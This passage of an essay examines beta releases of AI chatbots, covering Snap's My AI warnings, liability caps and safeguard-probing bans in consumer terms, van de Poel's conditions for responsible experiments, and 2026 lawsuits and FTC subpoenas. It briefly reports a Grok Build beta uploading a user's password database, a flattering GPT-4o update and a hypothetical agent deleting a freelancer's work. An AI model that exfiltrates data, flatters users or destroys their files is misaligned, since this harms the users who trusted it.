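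A beta label gives subscribers more warning than Facebook's users had, but it rarely specifies what may go wrong. My AI's first notice told people not to share confidential or sensitive information. In May 2023 Snap moved this instruction to a support page, leaving a notice that described My AI as an "experimental chatbot". The new wording was accurate but less useful, because someone who reads "experimental" may expect silly answers without realising that Snap will keep what they type about their health.

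A subscriber who can cancel can leave easily, but leaving can be harder for the people who get the product next. Only Snapchat+ subscribers could remove My AI from the top of their chat list. Free users could ignore it, and Snap collected data for My AI only if they used it. Leaving also doesn't undo any training a company has already done on someone's conversations.

### What the contracts say

The terms of service describe the company's relationship with its users from the company's side. The table compares the standard US consumer terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and X as of 2025. X's terms covered people who used Grok on X.

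| | OpenAI | Anthropic | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise that the product works | None, the service comes "as is" | None, "as is" | None, "as is" |
| Most the company will pay for a loss | $100 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is more | $100 or the last six months' fees, whichever is more | $100 or the last six months' fees, whichever is more |
| Testing the safeguards | No bypassing of safety measures | No jailbreaking without permission | No probing of systems for weaknesses |

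All three companies could also train on chats, depending on the user's settings. OpenAI had a separate clause for alpha, beta, preview or early-access features, which it offered for "testing and evaluation" without promising that a customer's content would be safe from loss or damage.

If a beta agent deletes $5,000 worth of a freelancer's work after she has paid $200 a month for two months, she could recover at most $400 under OpenAI's terms. On a $20 plan, she could recover at most $100. In medical trials, by contrast, researchers generally can't ask participants to give up their right to sue for negligence, and US rules forbid consent forms that do so.

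Consumer law can override parts of these contracts. In the UK, a company can't use its terms to escape liability for death or injury that its negligence causes. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and doesn't let companies exclude liability by contract. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and the loss of private data. A family might have a claim if a defective agent deleted their photographs, but the freelancer wouldn't, because the directive excludes data used for work.

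The bans on probing safeguards are meant to keep criminals from breaking a filter and then claiming they were testing it, but they also discourage the people best placed to check a company's claims. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that researchers risked losing their accounts or facing legal action for good-faith testing, and asked companies to promise not to punish it. A paying subscriber who wants to know whether the beta will leak her email has to rely on the company's tests or risk breaking the terms.

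### Van de Poel's conditions

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, offers a better standard for betas than medical research rules do. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience using it to know its benefits and risks well. By this definition, a chatbot becomes less experimental as the company learns about it, whether or not the company keeps the beta label.

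Van de Poel accepts that people can discover some risks only by using a technology, which is also the main argument for iterative deployment. But he lists 16 conditions for a responsible experiment in society, based on four principles from medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and being fair.

He asks that people know about the experiment, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw, and that a democratically legitimate body approve it. Together, these protections replace an absolute requirement for individual consent, which would be unworkable for many technologies. For example, nobody can get the consent of every person who might appear in an AI-generated picture or receive an email from an AI agent.

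Hardly any chatbot beta meets the last of these conditions. The companies chose when to release My AI and Grok, and regulators looked at them afterwards. Among recent releases, the US government's part in the limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol probably came closest to prior approval, but officials were concerned mainly with cybersecurity, and the public had no say.

His conditions on harm are easier for a company to meet. One allows an experiment only if there is no other reasonable way to learn the same thing. A developer that can replay a million old conversations with a new model should therefore do that before trying the model on subscribers. Another requires the company to scale up deliberately, so that mistakes stay small and it learns something at each stage. Anthropic's pilot of Claude for Chrome with 1,000 people did this quite well. Snap took My AI from subscribers to every UK user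 in 51 days, and its second assessment still had no extra measures for teenagers.

Van de Poel also wants experimenters to keep vulnerable people out or give them more protection, and to reverse or compensate any harm. The usual contracts meet these conditions poorly. Charging for a plan doesn't keep teenagers out, as Snap's figures show, and a liability cap of a few hundred dollars may be much less than the damage.

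Van de Poel doesn't explain how to weigh the conditions in his framework against each other, which is a weakness because a company could meet ten of them, miss six and call the result responsible. He intended the list as a guide to judgement, not as a score. For a chatbot, people who never agreed to take part can't protect themselves, so the conditions that protect them should count for more than those that protect a well-informed adult.

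### The case for consumer choice, and its limit

Many people would find all this excessive for a chatbot. Adults buy unfinished video games and try new restaurants in their first week without any ethics review. A beta subscriber has read a warning, wants the newest model and can cancel next month. If every change needed outside approval, developers would also release fixes more slowly. OpenAI corrected its flattering GPT-4o update within days, and a month-long review would have left people with the worse model.

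This is a good argument for letting adults take risks with their own time and work. But it requires that they know about the risks that matter, and companies sometimes don't tell them. A programmer who agreed to try the Grok Build beta could expect bad code, but had no reason to expect the tool to upload her password database.

The argument doesn't work for third parties. The women whose photographs people altered with Grok hadn't subscribed, and they had no more choice after X restricted some image requests to paying users. Snap's fifth assessment listed a milder risk, that users would tell My AI about other people and Snap would then process the personal data of people who had never chosen to use the chatbot. For example, a user might repeat what a friend had confided about an illness, and the friend would have had no chance to read My AI's notice first.

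The cap on liability in the terms binds subscribers but not third parties, who haven't accepted them. To sue successfully, though, a third party would have to find out what happened, identify the user or company responsible and prove that it caused the harm. A right to sue doesn't help someone who never learns that a fake picture exists. A developer therefore has a stronger duty to prevent harm to third parties than to warn its customers about it, and should give third parties a way to report problems without opening an account.

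Children fall between first users and third parties. A 14-year-old with Snapchat+ has chosen to use My AI, but to join a medical study the same child would usually need a parent's permission as well as agreeing to take part. About a year after the launch, Snap gave parents a switch to turn My AI off. A reasonable rule would be to keep a beta chatbot off for children until the developer has separately assessed the risks to them. This would delay some useful help with homework, but adults could still use the product.

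### Claims about safety

Consumer-protection law imposes a narrower duty, to tell the truth about a product. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers, including by leaving out something important. If a company advertises that it has tested a chatbot thoroughly for teenagers, it needs evidence for that claim. Stating in the terms that the software is unfinished wouldn't excuse a false claim.

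On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a similar suit by Florida in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. OpenAI answered that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". No court has decided who is right. The evidence will probably have to show what OpenAI knew when it made each statement, so the dates of its tests could matter as much as the results.

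The FTC is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer-protection violations, and confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both companies. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). A subpoena doesn't mean that either company broke the law, but it can reach test records that no subscriber could get, including records of unpublished tests.

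A lawsuit that Vergnolle cites accuses xAI of failing to adopt "industry-standard guardrails" for Grok. That complaint is about how the company built the product, so it doesn't depend on what xAI advertised. A law against false claims, by contrast, can reward developers for saying little, because a detailed safety report gives investigators hundreds of statements to check, while a beta released without one gives them very few. Leaving out a serious known risk can also be deceptive, but investigators first have to prove that the company knew about the risk, which is hardest when it never tested for it.
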